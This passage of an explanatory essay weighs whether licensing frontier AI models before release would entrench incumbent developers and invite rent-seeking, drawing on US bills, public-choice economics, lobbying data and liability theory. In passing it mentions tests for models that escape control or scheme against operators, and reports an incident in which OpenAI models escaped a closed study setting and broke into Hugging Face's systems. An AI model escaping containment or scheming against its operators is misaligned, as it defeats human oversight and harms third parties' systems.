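# Would licensing frontier AI models before release entrench incumbents and invite rent-seeking?

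## What a licence for frontier AI models would require

A pre-deployment licence for frontier AI is official permission that a developer must legally have before releasing a model. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. Few companies make them. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relayed a Reuters report that named only Google, Anthropic and OpenAI among American companies.

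Regulators already have to approve new medicines and aircraft before they go into use. Supporters of licensing want the same for frontier AI models because of catastrophic risk, the chance of mass deaths or comparable damage to society. A model might help someone make a biological weapon, or it might escape its developer's control. Critics reply that licensing would shield incumbents, the firms that already have a frontier model, and that companies would soon compete as hard for officials' favour as for customers. Others would prefer to have outside bodies check developers, or to require a licence but give officials little discretion to refuse it. As of early December 2026, no American federal statute requires a licence, though several bills in Congress would create one or something close to it.

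### One model, from threshold to withdrawal

Whether a company needs a licence to sell access to a new model depends on a coverage threshold, which several American bills define by the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The usual threshold is 10²⁶ operations. A hundred thousand high-end AI chips, each sustaining about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, would reach it in about 29 days.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938), which Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced in 2025, relies on that number alone. The earlier *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (Emerging Technology Observatory, 2024) also requires that the model be broadly capable or produce outputs in fields such as biology, nuclear development or cyber operations, and that people in the United States be able to use it.

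The main appeal of a threshold based on computing operations is that they are easy to count. But better algorithms can improve a model's abilities without a matching increase in computing, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, so a dangerous system might fall below the threshold. Hardware also gets cheaper, so a threshold that covered only the largest firms in its first year would cover smaller ones later. Under S. 2938 the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution.

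The company in the example exceeds the threshold, so it applies for a licence. S. 2938 would require it to hand over its code, training data, architectural details and model weights (the trained parameters) on request. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, so an agency that stores them has to guard them as well as the developer does.

Officials then try to make the model misbehave. S. 2938 would assign this testing to the Department of Energy, whose testers would have to match or exceed the methods they expect real attackers to use. Some evaluations would be classified, and outside assessors would take part where feasible. The testers would estimate how likely the model is to escape control, help a foreign adversary make weapons, threaten critical infrastructure or scheme against its operators. Other designs assign the testing to independent verification organisations, private bodies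 that government licenses to audit developers' safety practices.

Someone must then decide whether to approve the model, and much depends on the standard. It can be narrow, such as a maximum success rate for a fixed set of attacks, or as broad as "unacceptably dangerous". It also matters what happens when the agency misses its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework under which the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office, must evaluate each model before release but cannot block it. If CAISI misses its deadline, the developer may release the model anyway. The paper concludes that this requirement constrains developers only in proportion to CAISI's capacity. Under a strict licence, the developer cannot release the model until the agency approves it, so staff shortages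 at the agency can delay the release.

Approval usually comes with conditions. The agency might tell the developer to keep certain filters switched on, or to report incidents within days. It might also require new approval for every sizeable change to the model. Companies revise their models all the time, so the developer would have to keep returning to the agency. Another bill would count any later substantial modification towards the 10²⁶ operations, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

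A company can appeal if the agency refuses to license its model. Stan reported that the senators who negotiated a bill in September 2026 wanted to let developers challenge a block in federal court. But a court case can take a year or more and a model can fall behind the frontier in months, so a win might come too late to be worth much. The delay would do more harm to a newcomer with no other product to sell than to a large developer, which could keep selling its older models.

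Finally, the agency may withdraw a licence if a danger turns up after release. The developer can then switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall copies of an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The ban on release in S. 2938 extends to open-source models, for which the decision before release is the last effective one.

### Rules that fall short of a licence

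Several other rules resemble licensing but leave the developer free to release. Registration only requires a developer to tell the government that it or its model exists. Disclosure rules also require it to publish its safety plans or test results. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft, rests on transparency and accountability standards of this sort, according to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. In an audit, an outsider checks whether a developer does what it has promised. The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act combined disclosure, audits and incident reports, which is why the commentary *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* calls it a "visibility bill at heart".

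An emergency power lets officials stop a model, but usually after its release. A bill that Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced in July 2026 would allow the Department of Homeland Security to order a company to shut a model down in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Lieu's office presents it as an answer to deployed models that go rogue or lack adequate guardrails. Such a law relies on the government to notice the danger and act, whereas a licence would require the developer to ask permission before release. That shifts the burden of delay and doubt from the public to the developer, and most of the dispute over licensing is about whether the shift is worth it.

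### Barriers, rents and capture

One economic term in the critics' argument is "entry barrier", a cost or rule that a newcomer must overcome to compete with incumbents. For example, many American states require barbers to complete a thousand hours or more of schooling, which working barbers have already done. A barrier is not necessarily bad, and few patients would want to drop the requirement that doctors attend medical school.

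Economists use "rent" to mean income above what competition would allow. New York City capped its yellow taxis by issuing a fixed number of medallions, and around 2014 a single medallion sold for more than a million dollars. The metal plate itself was worth almost nothing, so buyers were paying for protection from competition.

Rent-seeking means spending money or effort to win rents through politics or regulation instead of through better products. For example, taxi owners may pay lobbyists to defend the cap on cabs, and that spending puts no more cabs on the street. The economist Anne Krueger named the practice in 1974. In rent extraction, officials obtain money or concessions by threatening to impose costs on firms, as when a restaurant inspector keeps finding violations until the owner offers a free dinner.

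Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates at the public's expense. In North Carolina, practising dentists held most of the seats on the state dental board, and the board told salons and mall kiosks, which charged less than dentists, to stop whitening teeth. In 2015 the Supreme Court refused to exempt the board from antitrust law. Capture can occur without bribes because the people who know an industry best tend to come from it, and very few people know frontier AI well.

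Discretion is officials' freedom to decide individual cases without published, binding criteria. A driving examiner has little discretion, because examiners work from a list of faults and any two ought to reach the same result. A town council has discretion when it asks whether a new bar would suit the neighbourhood, and the owner of a nearby bar has good reason to lobby against the application. Lobbying is most worthwhile when a decision could go either way, so the wording of a licensing standard affects rent-seeking at least as much as the existence of the licence does.

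### From Altman's testimony to the bills of 2026

The best-known early advocate of licensing frontier AI was Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, an incumbent developer. On 16 May 2023 he told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that a new agency should license AI efforts above a certain scale of capability and revoke the licences of developers that broke safety standards. He was thinking more of future systems than of the models available then. Christina Montgomery of IBM, on the same panel, preferred to regulate particular uses of AI.

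In September 2023 Blumenthal, who chaired that subcommittee, and Hawley, its senior Republican, published a framework for legislation under which an independent oversight body would license developers of sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, and of models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To hold a licence, a developer would have to maintain programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting. To guard against regulatory capture, the senators wanted strong conflict-of-interest rules for the body's staff.

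OpenAI had openly advocated licences, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* from CSIS, a Washington think tank, but federal officials later came to worry about overregulation and opposed even the states' attempts to regulate frontier AI. In 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal introduced S. 2938, which is tougher than their framework in some ways and vaguer in others. It would forbid a covered developer to deploy a model unless the developer takes part in the Energy Department's testing, and it would set a fine of at least $1 million a day. The minimum fine would probably have little effect on the largest companies, although Biometric Update judged it high enough to hurt them. Alphabet, Google's parent, reported about $350 billion in revenue for 2024, or some $960 million a day, so the minimum fine would take roughly a thousandth of its revenue. The ban on release would be a more serious penalty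 for Alphabet, while a start-up would feel the fine far more.

S. 2938 would require developers to undergo tests, but it would not itself create a licence. A developer would break the law by refusing the tests, but not by doing badly in them. Within 360 days, the Secretary of Energy would have to give Congress a plan for permanent oversight, and the bill's text on congress.wiki lists "licensing requirements" among the things the plan must recommend. If testing suggested that artificial superintelligence was likely to arise, the department would also have to draw up options that include nationalisation. The testing programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

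By September 2026, Senate leaders John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a stronger measure, Stan reported. It would impose a duty of care on developers of the most advanced models, requiring them to design the models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, and would let the government block unsafe releases. An aide and a lobbyist said the Commerce Secretary would also be able to request proof that developers were taking reasonable steps (Reuters, 2026, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*). The negotiators disagreed over who should run the safety tests, and the talks had stalled by 29 September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

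Two more detailed proposals followed. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, had written in September that he was glad the biggest AI companies were "clamoring for regulation" (Schiff, 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). A critic of licensing would read their enthusiasm as a warning. On 3 December he introduced the MONITOR Act, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer, describes it as a full licensing regime for advanced AI models. A new regulator in the Commerce Department would have to approve a model before its developer could release it, and independent verification organisations would do the testing. The article adds that the bill would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. The present arrangement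 is therefore a form of de facto licensing, in which firms wait for official consent although no law requires it.

Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, proposed the SAFE AI Act. Their announcement of 19 November, the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), covers developers of frontier models and includes civil penalties and emergency authority to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger. The discussion draft that followed goes further. According to Hashim and colleagues, government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before any deployment, including internal use. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI could also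 limit how fast a developer's models gain capability. The emergency power would start almost at once, but most of the rest would wait 18 months.

On this account, the two bills differ in what happens when officials do nothing. The MONITOR Act bars a developer from releasing a model without approval, while the SAFE AI Act lets a developer that has taken the tests and met the standards go ahead unless the Secretary objects. The difference may be small in practice, because a company with government evaluators on site is unlikely to surprise them with a release. Hashim and colleagues give no limit on how long a review may last under either bill, though such a limit would largely determine the burden on developers. A one-month wait would be an irritation, but after six months a frontier model could be no better than average among its competitors.

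Representatives Greg Casar and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Senator Bernie Sanders are promoting a more drastic bill, the Ban Superintelligence Act, which would require permission earlier, at the development stage. Wilkins (2026) summarises it in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*. A new Department of Artificial Intelligence would issue permits to work on "advanced" AI. Its secretary would define "advanced" and move the threshold as the technology progressed, which is more discretion than most proposals in this field would give one official. The worst offenders would face 20 years in prison.

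### The question in testable form

Judging whether a licence would entrench incumbents and invite rent-seeking means comparing the same industry with and without the licence. One can measure competition at the frontier by counting the independent firms whose models come close to the best of their day. Lobbying disclosures record part of what companies spend on influence, but they omit the concessions a firm makes quietly to keep an official happy. Nobody can directly observe a small probability of catastrophe, so evidence that a licence reduces it has to come from indirect signs, such as testers stopping dangerous models that developers would otherwise have released.

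A licence could reduce the number of competitors without making anyone safer, or it could reduce risk with almost no harm to competition, if any firm that can afford to build a frontier model can easily afford the paperwork. The effect also depends on how releases are handled without a licence. If officials already delay them informally, a statute with a published standard and a deadline might leave officials with less discretion than they have now.

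## The case that licences protect incumbents and reward lobbying

Critics who expect licensing to entrench today's AI leaders take most of their argument from economists who wrote about tariffs, airlines and liquor. Many of those economists belonged to the public-choice school, which assumes that politicians and officials pursue their own interests much as buyers and sellers do. The works critics rely on most date from 1967 to 1987.

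### The cost of fighting over a privilege

Suppose a government protects the only seller of some product from competition, and the seller raises its price from $10 to $11. Sales fall from 100 to 90. The remaining customers pay the seller $90 more in total, and the ten who no longer buy lose about 50 cents of benefit each, or $5 together. Economists used to count only the $5 as a loss to society, since the $90 merely changes hands. Arnold Harberger used that method to estimate that monopoly cost the American economy about 0.1 per cent of its output, according to Econlib's *Gordon Tullock*.

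Tullock thought this missed most of the damage. In *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft* (1967), he compared monopoly with burglary. A burglary also moves wealth from one person to another, but burglars spend time on it and householders buy locks. Similarly, a firm that expects $90 from a privilege will spend money to get it, and other firms will spend money to block it or win it. In *The economic theory of rent seeking*, Tollison (2012) gave the general principle that a transfer becomes a social cost once people use up real resources trying to capture it. Krueger's later estimates of the rents at stake in India and Turkey were many times Harberger's figure as a share of output.

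In his 1980 essay *Efficient Rent Seeking*, Tullock turned the idea into a small model in which n equal firms compete for a prize worth R. Each firm's chance of winning equals its share of their total spending. It works like a raffle in which a firm may buy as many tickets as it likes and the losers get nothing back.

Say one firm spends x and its rivals together spend Y. It wins with probability x/(x + Y), so on average it gains R·x/(x + Y) − x. An extra dollar raises its chance of winning by Y/(x + Y)², and the firm should keep spending until that extra chance is worth exactly a dollar, which happens when R·Y/(x + Y)² = 1. Because the firms are equal, Y is (n − 1)x and total spending is nx. Substituting these gives

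x = (n − 1)R/n² for each firm, and (n − 1)R/n for all of them together.

If four firms compete for a $10 billion prize, each spends $1.875 billion, for a total of $7.5 billion, or three-quarters of the prize. Each firm gains $625 million on average, but three of the four lose the $1.875 billion they spent. A firm that cut its spending by $1 billion while the others did not would reduce its average gain to about $470 million. With ten firms, total spending rises to $9 billion.

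These figures depend heavily on how much money sways the decision. Economists vary this by raising each firm's spending to a power, r, before working out the shares, which makes the total r times the figure above. Tullock's raffle has r equal to 1. If r were 0.1, which might describe officials who mostly apply a fixed test, the four firms would spend $750 million in total. If r were 0, money would have no effect and the firms would spend nothing. In this model, the amount of discretion a licensing law gives officials matters as much as the size of the prize.

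The firms also have to be equal. If an incumbent values the prize at $10 billion and a newcomer values it at $2 billion, together they spend only about $1.7 billion, and the incumbent wins five times out of six. A lopsided contest wastes less money but protects incumbents more, so low lobbying totals do not show that a licence is harmless to competition. Finally, the model treats all the spending as useless, though some of it is useful, as when a lobbyist tells an official something true about how an AI model works.

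A licence for AI models would also differ from the raffle because any developer that met the standard would get one. All the incumbents would share the rent from keeping newcomers out, so each would have a reason to let the others pay the lobbyists. Tullock's contest better fits decisions that favour one developer over another, such as whose model the testers look at first.

### Why a firm might welcome a regulator

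The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that an industry usually acquires its regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Politicians can tax, subsidise, fix prices and keep competitors out for the industry in return for votes and money. The public rarely outbids the industry, because a rule that costs each customer $3 a year gives none of them much reason to fight it, but may be worth millions to the firms it protects. Stigler pointed to the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not let in a single new trunk airline since Congress created it in 1938.

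Stigler's article has a stronger reputation than its evidence supports. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, note that the article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", although readers now associate it with that phrase. Stigler's argument rested largely on theory. An anniversary essay in ProMarket praises the article but puts overclaiming first among its weaknesses.

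Sam Peltzman makes a milder argument than Stigler's, summarised in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), that rules which improve health or safety can still favour large firms. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010 aimed to make American banks safer, but they brought high administrative costs, and many smaller banks left the market. Peltzman's argument is more useful here than Stigler's because someone who believes frontier AI is dangerous can accept it and still want a licence.

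The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) how a firm can profit from a rule that also costs it money. If an approval process cost every AI developer $60 million a year, an incumbent with 10 million subscribers would pay 50 cents per subscriber per month, and a newcomer with 500,000 would pay $10. Once the newcomer had to charge more, the incumbent might raise its own price by a dollar a month, and if its customers stayed it would be $60 million a year better off than before the rule. This can work without bankrupting the newcomer, and the incumbent does not have to sell at a loss first, as it would if it tried to drive the newcomer out by cutting prices.

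An incumbent gains from the rule only if its price rises by more than its own cost per customer. Incumbents that compete hard with one another might keep prices too low for that, and then the rule would hurt them all. So whether the leading developers would gain from a licence depends partly on how fiercely they compete.

Bruce Yandle, who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, explained in 1983 how such rules win public support. Some American states banned alcohol sales on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for the bans on moral grounds, and bootleggers gained because their legal competitors had to close for the day. Legislators could please the bootleggers while citing the Baptists' moral reasons. An essay from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists and the large developers as the bootleggers. Its author grants that the advocates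 are mostly sincere and some people in the industry share their worries. Yandle's story explains how a coalition forms, but it has no bearing on whether the Baptists are right.

Fred McChesney, a lawyer and economist, added rent extraction to the theory in 1987, pointing out that officials can profit from rules they never impose. One of his cases was a Federal Trade Commission rule that would have made used-car dealers disclose defects. The dealers contributed to members of Congress, and Congress vetoed the rule in 1982. On McChesney's account, a firm is most exposed when it has sunk money into something that officials can make worthless, such as a finished AI model. If a model would earn $500 million a month while it was at the frontier, an official who could delay its release by two months could threaten the developer with a $1 billion loss, and could ask for something other than money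 in return for not delaying it.

### The argument applied to AI

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute has made this case against AI licensing for longer than most. He and Neil Chilson made it three weeks after Altman's testimony, in the institute's *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”*. They argued that regulators devoted to one industry run the highest risk of capture, partly because the agency and the established firms both want to avoid disruption. They said incumbents who helped write the first rules would gain from raising their rivals' costs, and open-source developers would be among the losers.

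The two returned to the subject in 2026, after Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said the administration might release advanced models only once they were "proven safe", as with drugs. Their article in Out of Control, *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, argued that large firms can hire compliance teams and survive a delay, while start-ups and university labs cannot. They based this on evidence from drug approvals and had no measurement of the effect in AI.

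According to the R Street essay, the lead in generative AI has passed back and forth among five or six companies, with about ten more close behind, and quality-adjusted prices have fallen by about 80 per cent since 2023. Firms under that much competitive pressure may seek protection from the state. Large developers have also already paid to set up lobbying operations, while companies that do not exist yet have no lobbyists. The same market facts could support the opposite conclusion, since a moderate barrier may do less harm in a market where the lead keeps changing hands.

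Companies can also gain influence through their expertise. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how policymakers who recognise how little they know about AI ask for help from those who know more, who tend to be the dominant companies. Some supporters of regulation share the concern about licensing. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024) argues that licensing is impractical and anti-competitive, but proposes a dedicated regulator with enforceable standards.

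Technology companies made a related argument in July 2026, while Washington was considering what to do about open models. A White House official had accused Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, of building its strong open-weight model, Kimi K3, by training on the outputs of one of Anthropic's models. On 24 July, Nvidia published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) with Microsoft, Meta and 22 other organisations, urging policymakers in the letter to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They argued that open weights let start-ups and universities build on advanced models without training their own, and that the resulting competition extends to chips, cloud services and applications. They also argued that concentrating AI in a few closed models would weaken competition and create single points of failure.

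The letter does not mention licensing, but requiring a licence before release would be a heavy burden on open models. A developer that gives away its weights has less revenue to cover the cost of approval, and officials would probably be strict about a release that nobody can undo. The signatories themselves called the risks "real and distinct".

The signatories also had money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, so it does better with thousands of customers running open models than with a handful of closed developers that can bargain over price or design their own chips. Dell sells the servers. Hugging Face hosts open models, Mistral builds them, and Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator invest in the start-ups that use them. Microsoft sells cloud computing and owns a large stake in OpenAI, which did not sign. Neither did Anthropic, Google or xAI, according to Fox Business'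 *Nvidia, Microsoft urge US to avoid broad restrictions on open AI models*.

A public-choice economist would expect this division between sellers of closed models and firms that profit from cheap, plentiful ones. But the reasoning that makes Altman's request for a licence suspect applies equally to Nvidia's request for freedom, because Yandle's bootleggers, who back a policy because they profit from it, can favour deregulation too.

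### What the companies have spent

Federal disclosures show that lobbying by AI developers is growing quickly from a low base. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic nearly tripled its spending to $3.53 million and OpenAI nearly doubled its to $2.22 million, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of Financial Times reporting. Google and Microsoft held steady at about $6.5 million and $5 million. In the third quarter, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, 61 per cent more than a year earlier, according to the watchdog group POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). The three have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, the most of any large technology company, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying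 as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

Much more money has gone into elections. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) puts donations from AI companies, their executives and their investors ahead of the 2026 midterms at more than $180 million. The money went to groups that do not disclose their donors and to super PACs, which may spend unlimited amounts on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates.

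Two networks of super PACs dominated the spending. Leading the Future, which started in August 2025 with about $100 million, favours light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another of its largest donors (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave millions to a nonprofit linked to that network on condition that none of it was spent on elections, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to Public First (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*).

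The networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's RAISE Act on frontier AI safety and ran for Congress in 2026. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in the Democratic primary, and Public First spent about $15 million in his support. He lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Sledge found that by late October only 5 per cent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. One of the few large sums spent on those races was $4.8 million for a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

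These sums are small by the standard of Tullock's raffle. If four equal firms spent $180 million between them in such a contest, the formula would imply a prize worth $240 million, a trivial amount for this industry. Tullock puzzled over how little firms spend compared with what governments can give them. Free-riding may explain some of the gap, and politicians may sell favours cheaply. Money may also buy less policy than the model assumes, as the industry's results in 2026 suggest.

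Before most of this money arrived, Wei, Ezell and colleagues asked 17 experts from universities, government and civil society how the industry influences American AI policy (*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, 2024). Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies steer which problems policymakers discuss and which standards they treat as normal. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, ten mentioned influence over academic research, and nine mentioned companies' control of information that officials need. Campaign donations were not among the six channels the experts named most often, though they might be today.

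Wei and colleagues' study records informed opinion, and they interviewed nobody from the industry. The experts' main fear was that companies would bring about weak rules or none at all, which is the study's most awkward finding for critics of licensing. The study therefore defines capture to include lobbying that loosens regulation, whereas most commentators on AI mean only the kind Stigler described. A more recent paper, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), maps the industry's methods and draws on experience with tobacco, drug and oil companies.

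### Lobbying without licences, and developers who oppose rules

All this spending took place in a country with no federal licence for AI, so critics have to show that a licence would add to the lobbying or make it worse.

Critics reasonably argue that licensing frontier models would entrench incumbents and invite rent-seeking. A company that lobbies for a lighter law shares the benefit with every competitor. It has more reason to lobby for approval of its own model, because it alone benefits and each week of delay costs it money. Lobbying over individual approvals is also harder for outsiders to see than lobbying over a bill. The argument is weaker if officials already hold up models informally, because firms then have the same reason to lobby them today.

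A licensing agency would also attract lobbying from outside the AI industry. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) predicts that teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies would lobby any central AI regulator because AI threatens their incomes. If the agency can attach conditions to a licence, lawyers could ask it to forbid models to give legal advice. Incumbent developers would oppose that condition, and consumers would be worse off if the agency imposed it.

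The same author opposes a central regulator but finds technology companies "remarkably unlikely to lobby for regulatory moats" in recent decades. That is hard to reconcile with Stigler, as is the conduct of Leading the Future. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes how the group's backers set out to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who promote them. If the leading developers agreed that regulation would protect them, they would hardly have spent millions on both sides of the Bores race.

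Critics can answer that a company may oppose one rule to get another it prefers. A single national rulebook would spare developers from complying with many state laws and give them a single set of officials to lobby. Licensing could also entrench large developers that sincerely opposed it, if it slowed their smaller competitors more than it slowed them.

This answer defends the argument but makes it harder to test. If a developer's support for a licence counts as rent-seeking and its opposition counts as a response to rent extraction, neither is evidence against the theory. Motives are a poor test anyway, since Altman could have been both sincere and self-interested in 2023. Stigler's claim about entry is easier to check, because it implies that fewer new firms should appear after a government introduces a licence requirement than would have appeared without it.

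## The case that a licence is worth its costs

A licence could keep some newcomers out of the market and still be worth having if it prevented enough harm. Its supporters start from the idea of an externality, a harm that one party's decision imposes on others. A developer collects the revenue from releasing a model, but if the model helps someone start a pandemic, nearly all of the loss falls on people who had no part in the decision.

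### Why the threat of a lawsuit is too weak

Suppose such a pandemic killed a million people. If each death counts as a loss of $10 million, a little less than American agencies usually assume, the harm would be $10 trillion. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, according to Kahn's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (2026). Even if the pandemic wiped out a company of that size, its owners would lose less than a tenth as much as society.

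Suppose too that another month of testing would cost the developer $400 million and cut the chance of the pandemic by one in 10,000. The extra month would save society $1 billion on average, so it is worth the cost. It would save the owners only $96.5 million on average, so they would be better off financially if they released at once. Executives might test anyway, since they would live through the pandemic too, but a less careful competitor would then reach customers a month before them.

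The economist Steven Shavell set out the general problem in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983). In his model a firm spends x on care, which lowers the probability p(x) of an accident that does harm h. The best choice for society minimises

x + p(x)·h.

A firm that fears only lawsuits minimises

x + p(x)·q·min(h, y)

instead, where q is the chance that someone sues after an accident and y is the firm's assets. If a lawsuit is certain and the firm can pay in full, the two expressions are the same and the firm takes the right amount of care. With harm of $10 trillion, assets of $965 billion and an even chance of a lawsuit, the firm acts as if the pandemic would cost $482.5 billion, less than 5 per cent of the true figure.

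The regulator in the model, by contrast, cannot see how much harm each firm might do, so it sets one standard for all of them, which is too strict for the safest firms and too lax for the most dangerous. Regulation still works better than liability when firms' assets or the chance of a lawsuit are low enough, or when the firms pose similar risks. Often the best policy uses both, with a lower standard than regulation alone would need, because the fear of lawsuits leads the riskier firms to take more care than the standard requires. If that fear is very weak, the best policy is regulation alone.

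In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Shavell listed four factors that should decide between liability and regulation: whether firms could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue them, who knows more about the risk, and what each system costs to run. The first two favour regulation for an AI catastrophe. Suing a developer would be hard because victims would have to show which model had helped the attacker, and a court might blame only the attacker.

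It is less clear whether differences in knowledge favour licensing or liability. Developers know their own models better than officials do, which favours liability. But Shavell also considered a regulator that knows something firms don't about the size of the harm, and government testers with classified knowledge of weapons might be in that position. Running costs could be low if, as Belfield (2024) expected in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, only a few companies train frontier models, once or twice a year each. An agency with so few cases could test every model and set conditions to suit it, which would avoid the problem of a single standard. It would need a good deal of discretion to do so, which is what critics of licensing fear most.

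### What officials cannot undo after release

In most industries a recall limits the damage from a bad approval, but a developer cannot recall a model whose weights are public, and restricted weights can leak. Meta gave researchers access to the weights of its LLaMA model in February 2023, and within a week users had posted them on several websites in breach of Meta's terms. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) list the case among AI capabilities that spread soon after they first appeared. They point out that running a model costs far less than training one, so many more people could misuse a frontier model than could build it.

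Wrongly approving a dangerous model can be harder to undo than wrongly delaying a safe one, because an agency can approve the safe model a month later, but nobody can recall a dangerous model once its weights are public. Delay can also do permanent harm, though. If the safe model would have helped doctors or found flaws in hospital software, approving it later does not undo the harm people suffered in the meantime. The risk of an irreversible release therefore justifies waiting only while testers are still learning something useful.

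The argument is weaker for models that stay on the developer's own servers, though switching one off does not undo what users have already learned from it. Thieves can also copy a model's weights before release, and a release licence does nothing to stop that. Belfield wrote in September 2024 that no AI company yet had security likely to stop criminal syndicates or malicious insiders. Kahn reported that in July 2026 OpenAI models escaped the closed setting where the company was studying them and broke into Hugging Face's systems. A rule that applied only at release would have come too late to prevent that incident.

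### The blueprint of 2023

Anderljung and colleagues gave an early and careful statement of the licensing option. Some of the paper's 24 authors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, though they noted that not every author endorsed every claim. The ways they described to enforce safety standards ranged from voluntary certification, to an authority that punishes violations, to a licence.

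A deployment licence would work much like drug approval. The developer would have to show that it met specified standards, including a risk assessment and scrutiny by outside experts, and would keep the licence only while it kept meeting them. Models that pose no serious risk could be released without special restrictions. Models with some dangerous uses would need safeguards, such as identity checks on customers. If the developer could not reduce a severe risk with enough confidence, it should not deploy the model and should consider deleting it.

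Because a model can be stolen or used internally before release, the paper also suggested a licence for development, which might require strong security and a risk assessment before training begins. The United States has similar rules for experimental aircraft, which need a special certificate before test flights, and for laboratories that keep certain dangerous pathogens.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) proposed reserving licences for the highest-risk activities, where there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and weaker rules looked inadequate. It said that licensing the models of the day might be an excessive burden, and that the standards and tests a licence would enforce were immature. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) proposed a flexible regulator for Britain that would oversee the most advanced AI development by applying principles.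 Officials can keep principles current more easily than detailed tests, but principles also leave them more discretion.

The 2023 paper concedes much of the critics' case on competition. Licensing could centralise power in the companies that hold licences, regulators who depend on industry for expertise could come to share its views, and politicians could abuse the power to block models. The paper recommends subsidies for smaller developers, action against abuses of market dominance, and a waiting period before former regulators may work for the companies they oversaw. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the institute of one of the paper's six lead authors, also accepts that critics have reasonably called licensing anti-competitive, and suggests combining it with pro-competition rules.

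Some of these remedies would conflict. The agency would need people who understand frontier models, most of whom can earn far more at the companies. A rule barring them from industry jobs after they leave the agency would protect its independence but make it harder to staff.

### Who wants binding powers in 2026

Among developers, Anthropic has gone furthest in asking for government power over releases. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, its chief executive, Amodei, compares frontier models with aircraft and says the government should be able to block or reverse a release that falls short of high safety standards. In 2023 and 2024 he thought such rules premature because nobody knew what form the risks would take, and Anthropic supported transparency laws instead. He now considers the risks clear, citing mainly Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview, whose abilities alarmed cybersecurity experts.

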